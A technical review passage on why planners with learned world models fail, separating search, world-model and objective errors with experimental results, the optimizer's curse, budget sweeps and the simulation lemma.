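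The candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed in 68 tasks. In all 68, its real-outcome cost was higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3. For the reference plans, the predicted cost was too high, with a median of 0.58 against a real-outcome cost of zero.

All these failures count as world-model errors under the three comparisons, but the way the team built the tasks guarantees that result. The goal image is the frame in which the reference plan ends, so the reference always has a real-outcome cost of zero and no failed plan can score lower. An objective that ranked all the other plans wrongly would still pass, so checking the objective requires looking at how it ranks plans other than the reference.

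The team did this with four other plans per task, two from the planner and two taken from demonstrations. They measured the ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful plan has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failed one. A useless cost gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The objective separated successful plans from failed ones well when it was applied to real outcomes, with an AUROC of 0.94, but barely better than chance when it was applied to predicted outcomes, with an AUROC of 0.54.

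The gap is even wider within a task. Among pairs of plans for the same task, one successful and one failed, the real-outcome cost was lower for the successful plan in 98% of pairs, and the predicted cost in 25%. Without the reference plan, the figures are 96% and 26%. The predicted cost does worse than chance because the search has already selected plans that the model overrates.

Zhang and Li got a less favourable result for the objective on one Metaworld task, where the arm must reach a point beyond a wall. They scored the planner's pick on a scale where a random candidate gets 1 and the best candidate gets 0. Using real outcomes instead of predictions improved the score only from 0.94 to 0.83. This does not establish that the objective is also at fault, because none of the planner's candidates reached the goal within the plan's 30 steps, so the objective was ranking only failures. Jia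 and colleagues had shortened their tasks to avoid this problem.

Another possible explanation is that the planner considered so many candidates that it found plans that exploit the model's mistakes. The team repeated 28 practice tasks with 450 candidates, a tenth of the usual number. The planner solved fewer tasks, but none of its failures became search errors, because even the smaller set included a bad plan that the model ranked above the reference.

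### Why small and large prediction errors lead to different failures

A simple model of the prediction error, $\epsilon(a) = c(a) - c_{\text{real}}(a)$, explains the contrast. Let $\hat a$ be the candidate with the lowest predicted cost and $a^*$ the one with the lowest real-outcome cost. Since $c(\hat a) \le c(a^*)$,

$$c_{\text{real}}(\hat a) - c_{\text{real}}(a^*) \;\le\; \epsilon(a^*) - \epsilon(\hat a).$$

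The planner's loss from choosing the wrong candidate can't exceed the difference between two prediction errors. If the errors average zero, have scale $\sigma$ and are independent of the real costs, the expected loss is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ candidates. For 9,000 candidates, that is about $8.5\sigma$.

When $\sigma$ is small compared with the gap between good and bad plans, the planner picks a plan close to the best of its candidates, so a failure means that none of them was good. When $\sigma$ is large, the plan it picks tends to be the one whose cost the model underestimates most. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

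Real planners violate the model's assumptions, partly because prediction errors grow as plans move away from the training data. Jia and colleagues therefore use the formulas to derive predictions to test.

### Advance predictions about a larger search

One prediction concerned a search with four times as many candidates per round. If the world model is accurate enough, a drop in a plan's predicted cost should come with a drop in its real-outcome cost; otherwise, the two changes should be unrelated. The team measured this by rank correlation across tasks, which is 1 when the tasks have the same order by both changes and 0 when there is no relation. Before measuring the real-outcome costs of the larger search, they predicted a correlation above 0.2 on Push-T and below 0.2 on Metaworld.

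All four predictions held. For DINO-WM, the correlation was 0.51 on Push-T and −0.10 on Metaworld. For JEPA-WM, it was 0.24 and −0.02. The difference between the environments is statistically clear only for DINO-WM, since the uncertainty interval for JEPA-WM includes zero. With DINO-WM on Metaworld, the median predicted cost fell from 0.317 to 0.308 while the median real-outcome cost rose from 0.628 to 0.667.

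The team's prediction about success counts was less accurate. They expected the larger search to produce a net gain of at most three Metaworld tasks with either model, but JEPA-WM gained seven, with 15 new successes and eight new failures. In nine of the new successes, the hand or the object ended within half a centimetre of the 5 cm limit, so small changes could have determined whether many of them succeeded or failed.

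A larger search also tries different plans, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. In a later analysis, the team kept a fixed set of executed plans for each task and varied only how many of them the model could choose from. On Metaworld, going from one plan to 30 raised the share of tasks with at least one working plan available from 45% to 95%. The share that DINO-WM solved by choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost rose only from 45% to 50%. Choosing by the cost of the real outcome would have solved 80%. On the third of tasks where the model ranked plans worst, having more plans to choose from reduced success from 42% to 32%.

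### Which remedy worked for which fault

The team then tried to repair the planners with recorded demonstrations. They cut the recordings into short clips of actions and retrieved those that began near the agent's current position and ended near its goal position. The clips can enter the planner in several ways:

- A warm start puts 100 clips into the first batch of the search, which then continues as usual.
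- Averaging carries out the mean of the 30 closest clips and ignores the world model.
- Expanding the pool adds the clips to the final candidates and lets the model choose among them all.

A warm start or an expanded pool should help when the search is at fault, because the model ranks a good plan highly once the search includes it. Expanding the pool raised success on Push-T from 62 to 78 of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM. All 30 repaired failures were search errors, and none of the ten failures of other kinds improved. On the 112 Metaworld tasks, the planner selected an added clip once with DINO-WM and never with JEPA-WM.

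If the predictions are at fault, a plan that does not depend on them should do better. The team found averaging only after other ideas had failed on Metaworld, then tested it on 168 new Metaworld tasks. Before trying it in the other environments, they correctly predicted that it would do worse than the warm start on Push-T and Wall and at least as well on RoboCasa.

| Environment | Tasks | Main fault | Solved by warm start | Solved by averaging |
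| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | 96 | Search | 80 (DINO-WM), 79 (JEPA-WM) | 44 |
| Wall | 64 | Search | 59 (DINO-WM) | 3 |
| Metaworld, new tasks | 168 | World model | 100 (DINO-WM), 102 (JEPA-WM) | 127 |
| RoboCasa | 90 | World model | 77 (DINO-WM), 77 (V-JEPA-2-AC) | 88 |

Averaging fails on Wall because the clips go through the door at different moments, so their mean runs into the wall. On Metaworld, averaging beats the world model even when both work from the same 30 clips. With DINO-WM, letting the model choose among the clips solved 84 tasks, and a warm start from them solved 92. Choosing the clip whose real outcome scored best on the objective would have solved 134. A planner can't do that because it would have to try every clip first, but the result confirms that the objective would have chosen well given accurate predictions.

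The advantage of averaging is narrower than it looks from the totals. Averaging solved 47 tasks that the DINO-WM warm start did not, but in 26 of them the warm start had put the object in place and only the hand was out of position. Averaging gets the hand right because the retrieval looks for clips that end at the hand's goal position. When the team removed the goal position from the retrieval, averaging solved 13 of the 168 tasks instead of 127.

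### Changing the fault by degrading the model

Push-T and Wall are simple two-dimensional worlds, while Metaworld and RoboCasa involve robot arms moving in three dimensions. The labels might therefore reflect the kind of task more than the planner. To test this, Jia and colleagues stayed with Push-T and made the predictor worse by rounding its weights to fewer and fewer bits. They kept the encoder, objective, search and tasks the same.

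The table gives the share of failures that were not search errors on 32 practice tasks, then the number of successes on 96 new episodes.

| Precision | DINO-WM: not search errors | DINO-WM: warm start | JEPA-WM: not search errors | JEPA-WM: warm start | Averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 22% | 86 | 33% | 85 | 53 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 0% | 85 | 53 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 38% | 86 | 53 |
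| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 73% | 67 | 53 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 | 53 |

As the predictions got worse, failures of the other type increasingly replaced search errors. The rounding did not change how the objective ranked real outcomes, so this shift must come from the world model. The better remedy also switched from the warm start to averaging, but at a lower precision than the most common failure type did. At 6 bits, most of DINO-WM's failures were no longer search errors, yet the warm start still solved slightly more episodes than averaging. The warm start keeps most of the tasks that the ordinary planner already solves, whereas averaging replaces the planner on every task.

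A more distant goal can have a similar effect. When the team doubled the distance to the goal on Push-T, 13 of DINO-WM's 25 failures were no longer search errors, while 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 still were. So the type of failure depends on the model and the goal as well as the environment.

### Did the diagnosis choose better remedies?

The team turned the diagnosis into a rule for choosing between the warm start and averaging. The rule compares the share of all tasks that the planner fails for reasons other than search with the share that averaging fails, and uses the warm start if the first share is smaller. The team used the practice tasks to fix the rule's choices before running the new episodes. Over the ten combinations of model and precision, those choices solved 678 of 960 episodes, compared with 517 for always using the warm start and 530 for always averaging.

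But comparing plain success rates leads to the same choices as the rule. This method uses the warm start wherever the ordinary planner solves more practice tasks than averaging does, and averaging elsewhere. With DINO-WM, the planner solved 23, 17, 11, 0 and 0 of 32 tasks as precision fell, and averaging solved 13, so both methods choose the warm start for the first two settings and averaging for the other three. They also agree in all the other settings, and comparing success rates requires no reference plans or labels.

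Labels might still help to choose a remedy for each failure. The team tested this on the 188 failures that exactly one of the two remedies repaired. Following the label would have picked the right remedy in 151 cases, compared with about 136 if the labels had been shuffled within each setting. The search label was a strong guide, as the warm start repaired 71 of the failures with that label and averaging repaired five. The other label was weaker, as averaging repaired 80 and the warm start repaired 32. The result is clear for DINO-WM but could be chance for JEPA-WM. Over all 446 failures, choosing by label would have repaired 277, slightly fewer than the 287 repaired by choosing one remedy per setting.

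An engineer who can easily try every remedy should therefore try them all and count the successes. The labels show why one remedy works better than another, and that some will do almost nothing, such as adding good candidates on Metaworld. They are most useful when each remedy takes a lot of work to try, as it did for Ng's helicopter engineers.

RoboCasa offers a small test of such larger repairs. The objective ranked real outcomes well (an AUROC of 0.89 for DINO-WM and 0.97 for V-JEPA-2-AC) but ranked predicted outcomes badly (0.55 and 0.38). The team first tried a new objective, meant to be less sensitive to the prediction errors, and the planners solved 74 and 80 of 90 tasks, against 75 and 80 before. They then retrained the predictors on demonstrations from the kitchen, and the planners solved 82 and 84. So repairing the part diagnosed as faulty helped, and changing the objective did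 not. The gain is modest, partly because the tasks are so easy that a robot that stands still solves 69 of them.

Jia and colleagues note several limits. The evidence for search errors comes from two simple two-dimensional tasks, every experiment ran in simulation, and all the models except V-JEPA-2-AC share the same image features. Each diagnosis needs a known solution, which is hardest to get for tasks that nobody can yet solve. Averaging needs many demonstrations as well as the goal position, and on Metaworld a policy trained directly on the demonstrations did just as well, with 128 tasks solved against 127. The team tested the warm start and averaging only with single plans, but they tested the expanded pool with replanning on 65 Push-T tasks, where it raised the number solved from 50 to 62.

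## Testing the search: too little and too much

When the three comparisons show a search error, an engineer can find out why the search missed the better plan by changing the search while keeping the world model and objective fixed. The same experiments can also reveal a search that is too thorough and finds plans that only look good.

### Tests for too little search

Exact search gives the clearest answer where it is feasible. If a plan has eight steps with four possible actions at each, a computer can score all 65,536 plans. If the best one has a better predicted score than the executed plan, the search fell short. This test needs no reference plan, but someone still has to carry out the better-scoring plan to see whether the shortfall mattered.

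Exact search sometimes works in far larger spaces. A translation system multiplies the probabilities of successive words, so every added word lowers the score. Stahlberg and Byrne's search could therefore discard everything that begins with a partial translation once it scored below a complete one already found. They used the exact results to check beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only a fixed number of partial ones. A beam of ten missed the highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of sentences. A beam of a hundred took ten times as long and still missed it for 53.6%.

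A robot's predicted cost can rise and then fall again along a plan, so this pruning does not work there. The usual test is to search more. If success improves, as it did when Jia and colleagues searched four times as much on Push-T, that is good evidence that the original search was too small. A lack of improvement proves little. In *IMWM*, a planner with a learned world model solved 70% of 50 block-pushing episodes with 15 rounds of the cross-entropy method, 66% with 30 and 68% with 60. When the search started from a similar demonstration and used an extra score learned from demonstrations, the planner solved 94%, 92% and 96%. Extra rounds did not bring the same improvement, probably because later rounds sample from a distribution that has already narrowed.

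The paper also proves a worst-case limit. Suppose a plan consists of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1, the successful plans fill a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ at a random place, and every plan outside the ball has the same cost. After $n$ evaluations and one final choice, the chance of having hit the ball is at most

$$(n+1)\,c_m\,\varepsilon^m ,$$

where $c_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions. With ten numbers, a radius of 0.2 and 9,000 evaluations, the chance is at most 0.24%, and four times the budget raises the limit to only 0.94%. A better world model does not change it. Real planners do much better than this because their costs usually fall as a plan gets closer to working, which gives the search something to follow.

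Starting the search from a good plan tests whether it only needs help reaching the right region. *IMWM* took the recorded actions whose start and goal images were most similar to the current ones and centred the first batch on them. With the world model and cost unchanged, success rose from 66.2% to 88.3% on OGBench-Cube, a block-pushing task, and from 87.7% to 98.2% on Two-Room, where an agent must go through a doorway. On Reacher, a jointed-arm task, it fell from 83.2% to 64.8%, so a poorly matched start can make the search worse. When the world model is learned, even a gain is ambiguous, because the model also tends to predict well for plans near a demonstration.

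A more controlled version adds a known good plan to the final candidates, much as Jia and colleagues did on Push-T, to see whether the planner picks it. Planners that execute the average of the final batch need a small change for this test because averaging can lose the good plan.

The remaining test is a candidate audit, in which the engineer carries out the search's own candidates to see whether any would have succeeded, as Jia and colleagues also did. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) uses a graded measure called fixed-pool regret, which is the physical error of the candidate with the lowest predicted cost minus the smallest physical error in the pool. If the planner's choice leaves a block 6 cm from its goal and the best candidate would have left it 2 cm away, the regret is 4 cm. If the two distances are 31 cm and 30 cm, the regret is only 1 cm, even though every candidate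 in the pool was poor.

### A planner with true dynamics that still failed

*IMWM* combined a candidate audit with a swap test, in which the true dynamics replaced the learned predictor. The researchers kept the encoder, the cost function and the budget of 30 rounds of 300 candidates unchanged, and ran 600 episodes on each of two tasks.

| Task | Success, learned predictor | Success, true dynamics | Failures, true dynamics | Failures with no successful candidate at either logged replan |
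| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OGBench-Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 139 | 127 |
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% | 87 | 86 |

In nearly all the remaining failures, the search had found no successful plan. When the logged candidates did include one, the lowest-cost candidate succeeded in 95.6% of cases on Cube and 99.6% on Two-Room. With true dynamics, the objective was therefore a reliable way to choose among the candidates.

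But the audit does not fully rule out the objective as the cause of failure. It covers only 300 of the 9,000 candidates evaluated per replan. When any of those 300 succeeded, 93% to 95% of them did, which suggests that the search had already converged. An earlier round may have contained a working plan that the search dropped because its cost was not among the 30 lowest. There is a specific reason to suspect this on Two-Room, where *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* found that the latent distance to a far goal can fall as the agent moves away from it.

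Such a cost can rank a finished solution first but still steer the search the wrong way before it reaches one. The resulting failure can count as a search error, but a cost with a better slope might fix it as well as a better starting point would. The researchers limit their conclusion to these two tasks with this cost and budget. They excluded Push-T because restoring the simulator's state did not correctly restore the contacts between objects.

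### The optimizer's curse

More search also worsens the optimizer's curse, the tendency to pick an option whose value is overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for business decisions, where the chosen option turns out worse than estimated on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

The size of the effect depends on the number of options. Suppose $N$ plans are equally good, and let $Z_i$ be the amount by which the world model overrates plan $i$. Each $Z_i$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner picks the plan with the largest $Z_i$, which we can call $M$. For any $t > 0$,

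$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_i}\big] \;=\; N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of $N$ positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le \ln N / t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, so

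$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The limit is $3.38\sigma$ for 300 candidates, which is one round of a typical planner, and $4.27\sigma$ for the 9,000 candidates of a full search. If the errors are independent, the actual averages are about $2.9\sigma$ and $3.8\sigma$. The formula is looser for short lists. For ten options it gives $2.15\sigma$, while the average is $1.54\sigma$, according to a table by Smith and Winkler reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019).

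The chosen plan is overrated most when all the plans are equally good. The more the plans differ in quality, the more often the highest estimate belongs to the best plan. Shared errors also reduce the overrating. Suppose two equally good plans each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If both estimates always err together, that figure is 50%, and the chosen plan is not overrated on average. Similar plans tend to share prediction errors, so 9,000 candidates from a narrowing search behave like a much smaller number of independent ones.

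An overrated plan can still be the best choice. Suppose the real costs of plans and the prediction errors both follow normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, half of the chosen plan's predicted advantage over an average plan is then real. With 300 candidates, the predicted advantage averages $4.1\sigma$ and the real advantage $2.0\sigma$. With 9,000, they average $5.4\sigma$ and $2.7\sigma$. The larger search therefore overrates its chosen plan by more but still finds a better one.

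More search can do harm only if the errors are less evenly spread. Suppose that for one plan in 3,000, the world model predicts a perfect outcome but the plan fails in reality. A search of 300 random candidates has a 10% chance of including such a plan, and a search of 9,000 has a 95% chance. Learned models are prone to such errors on plans unlike their training data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the usual latent cost does nothing to keep a plan near that data, so the optimiser can lower the cost by moving the plan away from it.

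### Early examples

In Stahlberg and Byrne's 2019 translation experiments, a more thorough search clearly made the results worse. They ran their exact search on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, and measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Beam search scored 30.3 and exact search scored 2.1, because the empty translation had the highest probability for 51.8% of the sentences. With a larger version of the system, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8%. Requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence did not solve the problem, because many were then only slightly longer than the minimum. The bias toward short outputs is an error in the objective that the search errors had been hiding.

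The world model was at fault in an experiment from Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained a network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, then used an evolutionary algorithm to find a controller that survived as long as possible inside the imitation. A setting called the temperature controlled how random the imitation was. The scores are the average number of time steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

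| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers that did best in the imitation were no better than chance. In early experiments the agent had found movements that stopped the monsters from firing and made half-formed fireballs disappear, which does not happen in the real game. Survival was the right objective, so this is a world-model error. Raising the temperature, which made the imitation more random, made these movements unreliable, but too much randomness made the training less useful. Ha and Schmidhuber varied the temperature but not the amount of optimisation, so their results do not show whether stopping the evolution earlier would also have helped.

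Looking further ahead is another form of additional search. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015), the planner computes the best policy for an estimated model exactly, so it makes no search errors. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes it look about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, while a larger factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, determines how much later rewards really matter. If the model comes from $n$ observations of each action in each state, and rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss compared with the best policy is at most

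$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} .$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of dynamics. The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. The second term comes from errors in the estimated model and grows with the horizon, partly because more policies can then appear optimal by chance. With ten states and two actions, $|\Pi_\gamma|$ rises from one at $\gamma = 0$ to at least 256 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

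The best horizon therefore lies in between and lengthens as data accumulate. In 1,000 randomly generated problems, lengthening the horizon kept improving the policy's value in the estimated model, but the policy's value in the true model rose and then fell. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a statistical model fits its training data better and new data worse.

### Recent results on robot planners

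Similar effects appear in current planners, although most experiments do not measure enough to identify the cause. *HaM-World* (2026) changed only the planning horizon of a trained agent on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, returns on three of the four tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard six steps, even though the agent replanned at every step.

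*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for smaller search budgets that work as well as the full one. One planner, INTACT, uses search to refine the output of a learned policy. Cutting its budget to a thirtieth raised its success on Reacher from 85% to 100%. The extra rounds of search seem to have replaced good plans with worse ones. Other planners needed more search. Fast-LeWM fell from 95% to 89% on Push-T with about a quarter of its budget, and LeWorldModel's reduced budget on Reacher was still 80% of the full one. Several of the other changes in success are only a few percentage points and may be due to chance.

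The most controlled test changes a single decision. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, replayed the first ten commands of 16 Push-T episodes, covering eight scenes with each of two related world models. A small network then improved the next plan in 4, 8 or 12 steps, and every later plan in eight. The planner solved nine, eight and seven episodes respectively. The two lost successes occurred in the same scene, one with each world model, even though the predicted cost fell from 19.7 to 10.3 with one model and from 21.7 to 7.5 with the other.

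This shows that a lower predicted cost can precede a worse outcome from the same starting point, but one scene out of eight can't show how common that is. Chen lists possible causes, including the predictor, the distance measure and the later decisions. The planner carried out only five commands of each plan before replanning, so the final outcome also depended on later plans made without the extra steps.

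### Reading a budget sweep

A budget sweep runs the same tasks with increasing amounts of search. The success rates show where more search stops helping. To find out why, an engineer should also plot the chosen plan's predicted cost, real-outcome cost and intended cost against the search budget.

Take a delivery robot that again minimises minutes, while the site's staff add 10 to the cost of any delivery that crosses the lawn. These invented figures are averages over many deliveries:

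| Routes compared | Predicted cost | Real-outcome cost | Intended cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 14 | 19 |

All three costs fall when the search grows from 10 to 100 routes, so the smaller search was inadequate. At 1,000 routes the real deliveries are faster, but half of them cross the lawn. The intended cost rises while the real-outcome cost falls, which reveals a fault in the objective. At 10,000 routes the predicted time falls again, but the real time rises from 10 to 14 minutes because the robot has found routes where its map is wrong, which is a fault in the world model. An engineer who saw only the predicted cost would choose the largest search, and one who saw only the intended cost would stop at 100 routes without discovering either fault.

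If all three curves are flat, the search has either found the plan with the lowest predicted cost or become stuck. Starting it from a known good plan can distinguish these cases. If it then reaches a lower predicted cost than before, it was stuck.

The directions of the predicted and real-outcome curves matter more than the vertical gap between them. The optimizer's curse widens the gap even while further search is still improving results, as in the example where a planner expected an advantage of $5.4\sigma$ and got $2.7\sigma$. Further search does harm only once the real-outcome or intended cost starts to rise.

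A search budget consists of several settings, and a sweep should change one at a time. Larger batches explore more widely, extra rounds refine what the search has already found, and longer plans require predictions further into the future. *IMWM* varied only the number of rounds, so its flat results do not rule out a benefit from larger batches. Papers should also report these settings with any success rate. For LeWorldModel on Two-Room, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found success rates from 12% to 54% with the public code's search budget, and from 14% to 80% with the original paper's.

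The runs should share starting states, goals and, where possible, random seeds. Li and colleagues then count the episodes that only the smaller search solves and those that only the larger one solves. If each search solves ten episodes that the other fails, the success rates are equal, but the budget still changes the outcome of 20 episodes, which are the ones worth examining with the three comparisons.

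### Is the search at fault, or what it searches?

When more search makes the results worse, one view is that the fault is in the world model or the objective, not the search. The search is meant to find a low predicted cost, and it did. If the predictions were accurate and the objective correct, a lower predicted cost would mean a better result. Stahlberg and Byrne take this view of translation. They conclude that the systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors" and call this highly unsatisfactory.

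On the opposing view, the amount of search is part of the design. Every learned model is wrong somewhere, so an engineer who runs a powerful optimiser on one has made a predictable mistake. Jiang and colleagues treat the planning horizon as a setting to match to the available data, much as a statistician limits a model's complexity. The INTACT result also supports this view, since the same world model and objective gave better results with less search.

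The failure can be attributed to either the ranking or the search, because it needs both a faulty ranking and a search strong enough to reach the fault. Reducing the search or correcting the ranking prevents it. However, the best search budget depends on the task and the model, so a limit that works now may be wrong after the next round of training. Li and colleagues' choices ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full budget. Limiting the search also keeps the agent from finding good plans that need more of it.

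Correcting the ranking can remove most of the harm done by a strong search. Stahlberg and Byrne divided each translation's score by its length. On the 48% of sentences where the calculation finished in time, exact search improved from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, nearly matching the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. The search was as thorough as before, so the original score had caused most of the loss in quality. This supports labelling such failures as objective or world-model errors, as the three comparisons do, even when the quickest repair is a smaller search.

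Several repairs make the ranking more cautious. Ha and Schmidhuber add noise to the world model. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) train several networks to estimate the value of an action in a given state, and subtract a penalty from a plan's score where the networks' estimates disagree. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation and giving less weight to unreliable estimates.

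For example, suppose plans usually cost about 10, with a standard deviation of 2. A familiar plan has a predicted cost of 5 with a typical error of 1, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted cost of 3 with a typical error of 4. Bayes' rule moves the estimates to 6 and 8.6, so the planner chooses the familiar plan. If both predictions were equally uncertain, the adjustment would correct the overoptimistic predictions without changing the planner's choice. The method depends on knowing how wrong each prediction is likely to be. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and a penalty based on differences between their predictions won't detect it.

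Repairs to the search take less effort to try. Engineers can calibrate the budget on practice tasks, shorten the planning horizon or keep candidates close to recorded demonstrations. These repairs make sense when retraining is impossible or when the sweep shows that a wide range of budgets work well. But they leave the fault in the ranking, so the failures can return when someone moves the agent to a faster computer and lets it search for longer.

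## Testing the world model: which prediction errors mattered

Most wrong predictions do not change which plan an agent chooses, so a model's average error is a poor guide to whether the model caused a failure.

Suppose a delivery robot compares 100 routes. The fastest takes 9 minutes and the others take 20 or more. One map overestimates each of the 99 slower routes by 10 minutes. Its average error is 9.9 minutes, yet the robot still takes the fastest route. Another map is exact for 99 routes but predicts 8 minutes for a route up a ramp that takes 20. Its average error is only 0.12 minutes, but the robot takes the ramp.

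### Correcting one prediction at a time

When the three comparisons label a failure as a world-model error, two more calculations show which prediction was responsible. The investigator first replaces the executed plan's predicted cost with its real-outcome cost and checks whether the reference plan now ranks first ($c(r) < c_{\text{real}}(e)$). Then the investigator corrects only the reference plan's cost and checks whether $c_{\text{real}}(r) < c(e)$.

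| Correcting only the executed plan changes the ranking | Correcting only the reference plan changes the ranking | What produced the wrong choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | The prediction for the executed plan |
| No | Yes | The prediction for the reference plan |
| Yes | Yes | Both errors together |
| No | No | Either error would have been enough |

The robot's ramp case belongs in the first row because the prediction for the fastest route was exact. The door-opening failure on Metaworld belongs in the third row. The executed plan had a predicted cost of 0.79 and a real-outcome cost of 1.67, while the reference plan had a predicted cost of 1.00 and a real-outcome cost of 0. Correcting either predicted cost would have put the reference plan first.

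### Accuracy on actions nobody took

A planner needs predictions for many actions that never appear in the world model's training data. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) measured how much this matters on Push-T. One group of models learned from 164 demonstrations, and the other also learned from simulated continuations in which random noise altered the demonstrator's actions. All the models received the true positions of the block and pusher, and every planner used the same fixed formula as its objective.

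| Average over 15 training runs | Demonstrations only | With altered actions added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error on demonstrators' actions | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Error in the block's position on random actions | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Rank correlation of predicted and real costs | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Share of the target the block covered | 43.8% | 78.4% |

The two groups of models did equally well on the usual test, which uses held-out demonstrations. On random actions, however, the models trained only on demonstrations did slightly worse than a forecast that assumed no action, whose error was 0.023. An engineer should therefore test predictions on the kind of actions that the search proposes.

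The better models still overestimated how well the selected plans would work. On average, the models predicted that these plans would bring the block 10.9 pixels closer to its target, but the plans brought it only 1.2 pixels closer.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert and colleagues named this general problem "objective mismatch" in 2020. They describe two separate optimisations. Training chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded next states as probable as possible, and control then chooses actions to maximise the expected reward under that model:

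$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i).$$

The world model's training loss does not include the reward $r$, so it weights errors in states the agent will never visit as heavily as errors in states where a small error ruins the plan.

"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" tested how far a planner's reward could fall without its world model becoming less accurate. The experiment took a model for balancing a pole on a moving cart and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a heavy penalty for any loss of predictive accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy improved slightly. Because the search was designed to find a bad model, this shows that such models exist, not that ordinary training often produces them. The paper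 also examined ordinary training, using 1,000 models of this task and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. Planners tended to earn more reward with models that predicted expert runs better, but accuracy over the whole range of states showed no clear relation to reward.

"Objective mismatch" therefore concerns how engineers train the model. Lambert and colleagues tried to fix it by giving more weight during training to data near an expert's trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good trajectory in advance.

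### The simulation lemma

A theorem called the simulation lemma limits how much harm prediction errors can do. Kearns and Singh introduced it in work on how agents should explore. Suppose the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. A policy $\pi$, which is a rule for choosing actions, then has a value $V^\pi(s)$ in the real world and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ in the model. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the model's largest error in the expected reward. Let $\epsilon_T$ be its largest error in the probabilities of the next state, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the lemma states that

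$$\left|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the square of this quantity multiplies errors in predicting the next state, which makes them much more serious than errors in predicting the reward.

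Take $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the highest possible value 100. Suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state. One state then gets 1% too much and another 1% too little, so $\epsilon_T = 0.02$. The bound is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.02}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 99 .$$

A model that is 99% right at every step could thus misjudge a policy by 99 points out of 100.

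The bound is loose because its proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so after 100 steps it has misplaced everything and it still keeps adding. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the model and the world agree. Each step preserves at least $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of that share, which leads to

$$\left|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)} .$$

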